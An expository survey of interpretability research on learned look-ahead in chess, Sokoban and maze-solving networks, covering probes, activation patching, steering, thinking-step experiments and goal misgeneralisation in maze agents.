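# Learned look-ahead in chess, Sokoban and maze-solving neural networks

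## The games, the networks and the tools for reading them

Learned look-ahead is a neural network's use of future moves to choose its present one, an ability it acquires in training without anyone programming it in. An ordinary chess program looks ahead because its programmers wrote a procedure that generates continuations, scores the final positions and works back to a move. A policy network has no such hand-written procedure. It takes a game state, performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and outputs a probability for each possible action. Some policy networks still play very well. The one in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, running once per position, has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

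When such a network picks a move in one pass, its play alone cannot show whether it has represented the moves that follow, or whether an observer can read them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. A player can find a fork by working out that the opponent has time to rescue only one of the two pieces. A network could play the same fork because that geometric pattern usually turned out well in training. Researchers therefore look for future moves among the network's internal numbers, then change those numbers and watch whether the play changes too.

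### Chess, Sokoban and mazes

In chess, two players take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares, and a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot stop. In the research on Leela, a "move" means a single turn by one player, which chess players would call a half-move, so the 1st and 3rd moves of a line belong to the same side. Each move takes a piece from a source square to a target square. The principal variation of a position is the best line of play for both sides. In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Unless the rook move follows, the knight move just loses a piece.

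Sokoban is a single-player puzzle on a grid with walls, boxes and targets, in which the player must get every box onto a target. The player moves up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks it, nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there. If that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, though the player may still have many moves available. Most of this research uses levels with an 8×8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the agent loses 0.01 points per step, gains 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and gains 10 for finishing the level. The general puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which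 places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

Maze navigation is the simplest of the three games. The player walks through corridors from a start to a goal and can usually undo a wrong turn by walking back.

These games suit the question because their rules are exact. A researcher can work out what any sequence of actions would lead to, and can check a prediction about future actions against what happens. In Sokoban and mazes, the researcher can check the prediction directly by letting the agent play on and recording what it does. Chess is harder because future moves also depend on the opponent, and the policy network sees one position at a time. Jenner and colleagues instead compare the network's activations with the principal variation. They keep only puzzles that the network solves, because nobody knows which line, if any, it represents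 when it gets a puzzle wrong.

The board also helps researchers decide where in a network to look for plans. Leela computes its score for a move from the activations at that move's source and target squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might store future moves at their squares too. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on its neighbours, so Bush and colleagues reasoned that an agent that plans might well store each part of its plan at the square it concerns. A language model has no comparable map. Chess is also useful because people have written chess programs for decades and know what look-ahead consists of, and because the networks that play it are strong and were not trained for an experiment.

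### Layers, channels and attention

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The weights are the same for every input, so a plan for a particular position would have to be in the activations, the numbers the network computes from that position.

The Sokoban agents are convolutional networks. Their activations are arranged in grids called channels, each with the same height and width as the board, so a network with 32 channels has 32 numbers for every square. A convolution computes a new value for each square from a small patch around it, commonly 3×3, using the same weights everywhere (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). Whatever the network learns about pushing a box to the right therefore applies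 wherever the box is. The agents are also recurrent, which means they have a memory because they carry activations from one step to the next. They are model-free, meaning that they learned from reward alone, without a built-in game simulator or planning procedure.

The version of Leela in this research is a transformer, the design behind current language models. A language model keeps a separate list of activations for each token, a word or piece of a word. Leela has 64 squares in place of tokens, and keeps a list for each. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, describe the computation as a running total. If h is the list of activations for all positions, each layer performs

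new h = old h + attention update + MLP update

where the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Information passes between positions through attention. A layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of squares, which determines how much of the information at one square goes into the update at the other. On a chessboard that makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head. To find out whether a head brings information from h4 to g6, a researcher can look up one number.

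The network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one.

### Having a plan, using it and searching

When people say that a network plans, they may mean that it represents a plan, that the plan influences what it does, or that it searches among several plans. There can be strong evidence for one of these claims and none for another, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating them as the same claim.

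Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network represents a plan causally when two conditions hold. First, a simple model m must be able to predict the action a that the agent will take in a later game state s from s and the network's current activations z, so that a ≈ m(z, s) on average over future states. Second, if a researcher edits z so that m gives a different plan, the agent must follow that plan. The model m has to be simple because a powerful enough one could solve the puzzle by itself, and its success would not be evidence about the network.

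They define search as a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. Look-ahead requires less. A network looks ahead if it uses representations of future moves to choose the current one, even if it considers only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues limit their claim to look-ahead along a single line, and they did not test whether Leela compares lines.

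Bush and colleagues use an intermediate definition of "planning", which requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Older definitions in reinforcement learning usually also require an explicit world model, a component that predicts the next state of the environment. MuZero, which runs a tree search over a learned model, is the usual example. Bush and colleagues had to drop this requirement because a model-free agent has no such component and would fail by definition. Their looser condition is that the agent somehow predicts what its actions will lead to.

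An agent that holds one plan at a time and repairs it when part of it runs into a wall may plan in Bush and colleagues' sense, because the repair is a kind of evaluation. But it doesn't search in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, because it never chooses between rival plans. The two groups studied the same type of Sokoban agent. Bush and colleagues describe a process resembling search, while Taufeeque and colleagues report, with low confidence, that their agent does not search by generating and valuing several plans. The two groups differ partly on what the agent does and partly on what "search" means.

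### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations. Most of the probes in this research are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. One of Bush and colleagues' probes takes the 32 activations at a single square of the Sokoban board, in a single layer, and outputs a score for each of five classes. Four classes stand for the direction in which the agent will next move onto that square, and the fifth, NEVER, means that the agent will not move onto it again in the episode. Each class's score is w·g, where g is the list of activations and w is that class's list of 32 weights, so the probe has 160 parameters. To get the correct answers, Bush and colleagues ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes and labelled every square using the agent's later moves. They then tested the probe on another 1,000 episodes.

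Accuracy is a poor score for this task, because the agent never returns to most squares. The precision and recall figures that Bush and colleagues publish imply that about four squares in five carry the label NEVER, so a probe that gave that answer every time would be about 80% accurate and useless. They report macro F1 instead. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

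F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A probe that always outputs NEVER has an F1 of about 0.89 on that class and zero on the other four, for a macro F1 of 0.18.

A high probe score needs a baseline, since the probe may be computing for itself what the researcher credits to the network. One baseline is a probe on the raw input. When Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the contents of each square, it scored 0.90 on NEVER, 0.23 on RIGHT and zero on the remaining directions, for an average of 0.23. The probe on the agent's third layer averaged 0.85. Part of that gap arises because the raw-input probe sees only one square, whereas the activations at a square already contain information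 from elsewhere on the board. Giving both probes a 3×3 patch helps the raw-input probe much more, raising its average to 0.46, but the probe on the agent still scores higher, at 0.90.

The other common comparison is a network with the same design and random weights. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) notes that probes can extract a surprising amount even from random features. A random network also mixes information from across the board, so in that respect it is a fairer baseline than the raw input. Jenner and colleagues used this control in chess. Their probe for the 3rd move's target square was right 92% of the time on Leela and 15% on a randomly initialised copy.

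John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a third check in 2019 for language models. Researchers retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels, then subtract its score on this meaningless task from its score on the real one. Hewitt and Liang called the difference selectivity. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity, while more complex ones could reach high accuracy by memorising. Belinkov cites a counterargument to favouring simple probes, by Pimentel and colleagues, that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. That seems right for measuring information, but it is less useful for testing whether the network has represented its plan in a form that its own later layers could easily use, and the game researchers have mostly kept their probes simple.

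Even a probe that beats all of its controls does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Fitting the probe does not involve the network's output, so the probe may be reading information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained language models on data where one linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, since the network may hold the information in a form that a simple probe cannot extract.

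### Patching, ablation and steering

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers interfere with its computation while it runs. In activation patching, they first run the network on two inputs, called clean and corrupted, and store the activations. In chess, the corrupted input might be the clean position with one piece added or removed. They then run the network on the clean position again, but replace the activations of one part, such as one square in one layer, with those from the corrupted run, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The effect of the patch is the correct move's score in the clean run minus its score in the patched run. A large effect means that the part held information that the network needed and that differed between the two positions.

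The choice of corruption determines what the experiment can find. If the two positions differ in many ways, most of the activations will differ too, and nearly every patch will worsen the network's output. Jenner and colleagues therefore wanted small changes to the board that change the best move for reasons a shallow rule would miss.

The experiments on Leela measure a patch's damage in log odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that. In one of the main experiments, the patch lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size divides the odds by about 6.6, which takes a move from a probability of 50% to roughly 13%, from 90% to 58%, or from 10% to under 2%. The unit suits networks that end in a softmax, because lowering one move's logit by 1.88 and leaving the others alone lowers its log odds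 by exactly that amount, whatever its starting probability.

Ablation removes part of a network's computation, usually by setting that part's activations to zero. If the network then plays worse, the part contributed something. But zero may be a value the part never takes in normal operation, in which case some of the damage comes from giving later layers inputs unlike any in training. For this reason, some researchers substitute the average activation. The size of the ablation also matters. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compared zeroing 59 channels of their Sokoban network with zeroing the other 37, they also zeroed a random 37 of the 59, because the larger group might have done more harm merely due to its size. An ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the part was unused. Barez and colleagues point out that networks often hold the same information in several places,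 so another pathway can make up for the loss.

Steering adds a vector to a network's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The weights of a linear probe can serve as that vector. To make the Sokoban agent represent "will move onto this square going down", Bush and colleagues add the probe's weights for DOWN to the activations at that square. If the agent then takes the detour that the edit describes, the direction found by the probe matters to the agent's behaviour. A large enough push in any direction will disturb a network, so as a control they add vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length. Ablation can be a special case of steering. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, add a multiple of a feature's own contribution to Leela's activations, and a multiple of −1 cancels that contribution.

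Successful steering shows that the added vector influences behaviour, but not how, because the vector may act on several features at once or produce the behaviour in a way the network does not normally use. Unsuccessful steering is harder to interpret. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained one probe to predict the directions in which boxes would move and another to predict the directions in which the agent would move, with F1 scores of 86% and 72%. Even when an edit counted as successful if it diverted the agent to any one of the possible alternatives, edits with the box probe worked in 82.5% of cases and edits with the agent probe in only 20.7%. The low rate for the agent probe does not establish that the network stores the agent's route but barely uses it, because edits to that route worked in 53% of cases when Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later edited the network's channels directly,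 without a probe. They attributed the remaining shortfall to their test, which included steps on which the agent was pushing a box, when its actions depend on the plan for the box.

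## 2019 to 2022: networks that solve more puzzles with more computation

Researchers first suspected that a model-free agent could plan because of how it played, several years before anyone read a plan out of its activations. Programs that planned usually had the planning built in. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, knows the rules of its game and runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It plays out many lines from the current position, uses more computation on the lines that have gone well so far, and picks its move from the results. A neural network proposes moves and scores positions, but people wrote the search. People also wrote the search for its successor, MuZero, although MuZero learns its model of the game.

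Some researchers had instead kept the training model-free and built the structure of a planning algorithm into the network. I2A simulates futures with a learned model, ATreeC expands a small tree of actions, and a value iteration network (VIN) repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether any of this structure was necessary. They built an agent from standard recurrent parts, trained it by reward alone and compared it with the specialised designs.

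### The DRC agent

The architecture is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Most later work on Sokoban studies DRC(3,3), which has three recurrent layers and runs them three times per action.

At each step of the game, an encoder made of two convolutional layers turns the picture of the level into 32 channels of 10×10 squares (the playing area plus a border of wall). These go to the three recurrent layers, which are ConvLSTMs. An LSTM is a unit with a memory and learned "gates" that control how much of the memory to keep and how much to overwrite. A ConvLSTM computes its gates by convolution, so its memory is also a grid laid out like the board. Each number c in the memory changes as follows:

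new c = f × c + i × tanh(u)

output h = o × tanh(new c)

Here u is the proposed new content, and the gates f, i and o take values between 0 and 1. The layer computes all four from 3×3 patches of the encoded picture, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer uses the top layer's previous output in place of a lower layer's, so information also flows back down.

A tick is one pass through the three layers. The agent runs three ticks per action with the same weights each time, so it applies nine layers in sequence. A 3×3 convolution carries information only one square, so Guez and colleagues added a shortcut that takes each channel's average and maximum over the whole board and feeds them back to every square. After the third tick, a small network turns the top layer's output into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. The memory carries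 over to the next step, so if the agent has worked out part of a plan, it doesn't have to start again after each move.

Training compares the reward g that followed an action with the agent's own estimate v, and shifts the weights in the direction

(g − v) × ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the agent gave to the action it took. Actions that turned out better than expected become more likely, and the others less likely. The agent never receives a correct solution. Rewards shrink by 3% for every step of delay, so the 10 points for finishing a level count for about 4 when the end is 30 steps away. The levels came from Boxoban, a collection that the researchers generated by computer and released, with 900,000 ordinary ("unfiltered") training levels and separate sets of medium and hard ones.

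### Success rates, small training sets and extra boxes

Guez and colleagues took an explicitly behaviourist approach. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and looked for the effects of planning, whatever the mechanism. They expected three effects. An agent that plans should handle layouts it has never seen, because it works out each one when it encounters it. It should need fairly little training data, since the rules of a game are easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also perform better when it has more time to compute.

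On unseen unfiltered levels, the DRC agent beat every alternative they tried:

| Agent | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep convolutional network without memory) | none | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | none | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | simulated futures | 21% | 84% |
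| LSTM whose memory is a flat list | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | tree of actions | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | value iteration | 12% | 56% |

I2A's inventors had reported 90%, under somewhat different training conditions. Bush and colleagues cite later results in which DRC agents also outperform MuZero at Sokoban. In a simpler navigation task, the VIN's built-in structure helped early in training. After 1 million steps, the VIN solved 80% of levels and the DRC agent 30%. After 10 million steps, the DRC agent solved 99% and the VIN 97%.

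The 99% is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because an agent that could not carry a plan from one move to the next still solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. Guez and colleagues trained this agent, a DRC(1,1) with one layer and one tick, and wiped its memory at every step. They then made the medium set by keeping only newly generated levels that it failed ten times in a row. The medium and hard levels are therefore a better test, and the best agents solved 95% and 80% of them, respectively. The hard-level result came from a DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick, which took less than 48 minutes over the whole set. A conventional hand-written tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) solved more of the hard levels, 94%, but took 10 hours.

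To test data efficiency, the researchers restricted training to 10,000 levels. DRC(3,3)'s success rate was then 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for the smaller DRC(1,1). They also trained agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven. At seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and still solved more than 90% of levels, while DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 points. I2A lost 34 points in its inventors' version of the test. Surprisingly, the larger network overfits less. Guez and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained both networks to imitate an expert, and they connect it with other findings that architecture and data matter more for generalisation than size. Convolution's shared weights probably explain some of the effect.

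### Thinking steps

The effect of extra thinking time drew the most attention. Guez and colleagues made trained agents take up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. On a thinking step, the agent sees the same observation again and its chosen action is not carried out, so only its memory changes. Success on medium levels rose by about 5 percentage points, measured on five trained networks and the same 5,000 levels. The LSTM with a flat memory did not improve.

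Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues later replicated the agent, training it on unfiltered levels for 2 billion steps, and released it publicly. Their DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of medium levels without extra thinking steps. Six thinking steps raised that by 4.7 points, to about 81.3%, and the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. In a later paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report the same gain for the same network, but from showing it the first observation ten times. Six is probably the right number, because it comes from the paper that plots success against thinking steps. Ten was the maximum in the original experiment, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues seem to have combined that number with the replication's result.

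The gain was larger on levels with longer optimal solutions. On levels that the agent failed without thinking steps but solved with six, it had been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which suggests that the extra time mostly prevents hasty and irreversible moves. The replication deducted 0.1 points per step, ten times the penalty in Guez and colleagues' paper, so its agent had a stronger incentive to finish quickly. The agent sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, apparently to get extra computation. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training.

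If the agent were running something like a textbook search, thinking steps should help most on levels that take a lot of searching. To test this, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues counted how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine on each level. They found no correlation between that count and the number of thinking steps the agent needed. This is evidence against a search resembling A*, though the agent could still be planning in some other way.

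### Maze solvers that run for longer

A group led from the University of Maryland found a larger effect of the same kind in mazes (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021, *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*). They trained networks on pictures of mazes paired with pictures of the shortest path, so the networks learned from correct answers rather than by moving through mazes. Each network repeats one block of four convolutional layers, and researchers can change the number of repeats after training. The training mazes measured 9×9 pixels, or 5×5 cells, because the walls take up pixels too. The test mazes measured 13×13 pixels, and a solution counted only if every pixel was right.

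Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations, and more than 70% when run for 25. Feed-forward networks, whose layers all have separate weights, generalised less well at every depth tested. Extra iterations also let information travel further across the picture, which alone could have explained the gain. But when the researchers widened the reach of the filters in both kinds of network, the recurrent networks still did better, scoring 50.5% against 26.5% at a depth of 36 layers.

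These networks produce a full picture of the path at every iteration, so their progress is visible. In one example, the picture shows two routes leading away from one end of the maze at the fourth iteration and only the correct one at the seventh. By the ninth, a few pixels are wrong again. The researchers also trained networks on 600,000 easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. Extra iterations helped there too, but only modestly.

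The pixels that went wrong again were an early sign of a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, named "overthinking". When the earlier networks ran for many more iterations than in training, their answers fell apart. Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, which they called recall, feeds the original maze x back in at every iteration, so that the activations φ follow

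φ(k) = r(φ(k−1), x)

where r is the repeated block. Under the other change, a progressive loss, training runs the network for a random number of iterations, treats the result as a fresh starting point and rewards improvement from there. The network cannot then learn behaviour tied to, say, the fifth iteration.

With both recall and the progressive loss, a network trained only on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. Without the progressive loss it solved 83%, and without recall it failed. The network with both also solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201, using 2,000 iterations, and most of the failures were wrong by a single pixel. The largest example, at 801×801, took 20,000 iterations.

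Bansal and colleagues also let the network solve a maze, then set all its activations to zero after 50 iterations, and it solved the maze again. When they replaced its activations with those from a different maze, it returned to the right solution for the maze in its input. The network keeps correcting its state to fit the maze in its input, which a memorised sequence of operations would not do.

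### Which changes to a maze break the solver

These tests varied only maze size. Every maze had exactly one route between any two points, and every start lay at a dead end. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested Bansal and colleagues' trained network on mazes that differed in other ways. They confirmed that the network could handle larger mazes, as it solved every test maze up to 99×99 with 3,000 iterations. But when they allowed the start to have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and more iterations did not restore it. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they added loops, and on those mazes the output stopped changing after 30 iterations.

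The network's failures on mazes with loops suggested that it had learned an algorithm called dead-end filling. This algorithm walls off every cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats until no such cells remain. In a maze without loops, the remaining cells form the solution. Loops have no dead ends, so the algorithm leaves them in place, and the network's wrong answers contained such leftover loops. Across 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops, the network's output, including its mistakes, matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. The match is incomplete because dead-end filling, unlike the network, has no trouble with a start that has several neighbours.

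Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes that included loops. Even a very small number of loops in training greatly improved overall accuracy, but these networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could not identify an algorithm in their behaviour. Bansal and colleagues had attributed the success of such networks to their settling into a fixed state once they have the answer. Knutson and colleagues found that on most mazes the network instead ends up alternating between two internal states and still gives the right answer.

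### Why better scores could not settle the question

Dead-end filling can pass the behavioural tests without planning. It handles mazes far larger than any in training, and it needs more iterations for larger mazes because each round shortens a dead-end corridor by only one cell. Yet it only counts each cell's open neighbours, and never generates a candidate route from the start or predicts where a move would lead. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that this network plans, on much the same evidence that Guez and colleagues had for the DRC agent.

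The DRC agent could have learned many rules of thumb about which boxes are stuck and which targets to fill first. Extra ticks could make those rules more accurate by bringing in information from further across the board. Bush and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether the agent's apparent planning is "a result of complex learned heuristics". Sokoban is much harder than a maze without loops, and no simple local rule is likely to solve every puzzle, but the agent could still rely on rules of thumb because it does not solve every puzzle. The flat LSTM's failure to improve does not rule this out either, since that network was a much weaker player to begin with.

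Two procedures can give the same answers but differ in their intermediate states. Knutson and colleagues note that agreement at every iteration would be stronger evidence than agreement between final outputs, and they cite some evidence that the maze solver and dead-end filling agree in this way. This comparison is possible in mazes because the solver's output layer can turn any intermediate state into a picture of the path. The DRC agent's output layer gives only the next move and an estimate of future reward, so researchers would have to look in its memory for any plan for later moves.

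## 2023 and 2024: goals and maps inside maze-solving networks

Researchers who looked inside maze-solving networks in 2023 and 2024 found goals, maps and, in one case, routes. A goal is the place the agent is heading for, a map records which squares connect, and a route is the sequence of squares the agent will pass through. Only a route is a plan as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, a sequence of future actions. Someone who knows the goal can predict where the agent will probably end up, and with the map as well they can predict its path, provided that the network takes the shortest one. A route shows the next moves directly.

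### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent may keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. In one of them, a network learned to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went competently to the top-right corner. During training, going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward.

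Their definition of goal misgeneralisation separates it from plain incompetence. Let τ be the agent's path through the new environment. One can ask how probable τ is for a mixture of policies that each maximise some reward, p_agent(τ), and for a mixture of policies that are not optimised for anything, p_device(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

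p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

A mouse that bumped into walls at random would fail this second condition.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues trained other networks with the cheese placed at random within a region in the top-right corner. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere, but it still tended to go to the corner until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was normally at the right-hand end of the level, moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

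One reason to look for an agent's goal inside its network is that the reward is not enough to predict which goal the agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

### Predicting cheese or corner from the maze alone

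*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these networks, which was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It has no memory, so it chooses each move from the current picture of the maze and cannot carry a plan over from the previous move.

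These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. The path from the start to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner usually run together and then split. Mini and colleagues call the square where the paths split the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the region where it appeared during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs, so an observer who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often.

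A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, raised the accuracy to 82.4% on held-out mazes. It used three features:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to fetch the cheese when any of these was larger. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Removing it reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other features reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

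The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square was the surprising one, since a mouse that only minimised its walking would respond to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it. The evidence for this is fairly thin, partly because straight-line distance and number of steps from the decision square have a correlation of 0.89, so their effects are hard to separate. When they repeated the regression on thirteen networks with different training regions, straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The other two features had effects with the same sign in all thirteen.

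### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels by eye and found eleven whose positive values moved when the cheese moved. Channel 55, for example, has a patch of positive values at the cheese's position and is mostly negative elsewhere.

To test what these channels contribute, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze, a form of activation patching they call resampling. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the positions differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions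 differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese, along with some other information.

A second measure showed a weaker contrast. Across all the squares of 30 mazes, the action probabilities shifted by an average of 1.26% when the other maze had its cheese in a random place and 0.88% when the cheese positions matched. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the shifts were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues point out that this average does not distinguish many trivial changes from a few changes at squares where the mouse has a real choice. That is fair, but 0.88% is still a large shift for channels that should have made no difference.

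The researchers then tried to redirect the mouse by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position where they wanted the mouse to go, and left the other 32,767 alone. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed

P = (π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(aₜ))^(1/t)

where π(a) is the probability that the edited network gives to each of the t actions on the direct path to the target. In 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These numbers are averages per step, and the mouse's chance of reaching the target directly is much lower. If each step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the whole path without a wrong turn only about 1.3% of the time. In practice the results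 are uneven, with some squares easy to target and others nearly impossible.

The edit works best near the path from the mouse's starting point in the bottom-left corner to the top-right corner, and gets less reliable farther from it. The group had described its first results in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023). In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers guessed that in the largest mazes the edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

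### The cheese vector, and whether the network encodes a goal

Mini and colleagues also steered the network with a "cheese vector". They ran it on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted one layer's activations in the second run from those in the first. They then subtracted this difference from that layer's activations at every later step. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of a similar size instead just made the mouse's behaviour incoherent.

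Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. Subtracting it also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Both results suggest that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location. In many mazes, subtracting it made the mouse behave exactly as it did when the researchers removed the cheese from the picture, though in a few the behavior differed.

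In the discussion of the blog post, a reader objected to calling channel 55 part of the agent's motivation, because a channel that tracks the cheese could simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The researchers replied that a motivation has to consist of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations. They used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that draws the mouse towards a place, which includes information about that place. They also noted that editing channel 88 has nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to something simpler, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent with complicated plans, and the researchers agreed.

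The reader's description fits the cheese vector better, since a stronger attraction to cheese should have transferred between mazes wherever the cheese was. The distinction has little practical effect for this network, because the cheese's position matters in the game only as a place to go. But channel 55 does not show whether the mouse will go there, because it also marks the cheese in mazes where the mouse heads for the corner. The channel identifies one possible destination, and an observer still needs something like the regression to guess which destination the mouse will choose.

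### Agents with more than one goal

In a follow-up, a researcher studied an agent that has to pursue several targets in turn. In the game Heist, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers, and the same channels responded to all the targets, at different levels. Activation was strongly negative at the places where the agent still had to go, and rose towards zero as it collected each object.

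The researcher then put the keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze with no locks, so that the agent could go straight to any of them. It still went for the blue key first 93% of the time, following the order it had learned in training. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. This edit imitates a later stage of the game, when fewer objects remain and activations are generally higher. Zeroing the activations in three arms sent the agent into the fourth in every trial. Linear probes on the third layer identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. That is much more informative than a channel that marks the cheese whether or not the mouse will fetch it. The results come mainly from one network at one point in its training, and some edits pushed activations outside their normal range.

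Researchers do not always find a goal inside a network. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studied a 5-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Linear probes on the network's activations could predict which item the agent would gather or craft next, but probes on the raw observation did equally well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next task obvious. Steering with the probes' weights did not change what the agent pursued. Copying a small set of weights from a version of the agent retrained on a new reward did, but the write-up attributes this to goal-specific reflexes rather than long-term reasoning.

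### Maps inside maze transformers

Another group of researchers trained transformers on mazes written as text. The text lists every pair of connected squares in random order, then gives the start and the goal. The transformer has to write the shortest path one square at a time. It never receives a picture, so it would have to build any overall map of the maze from the list.

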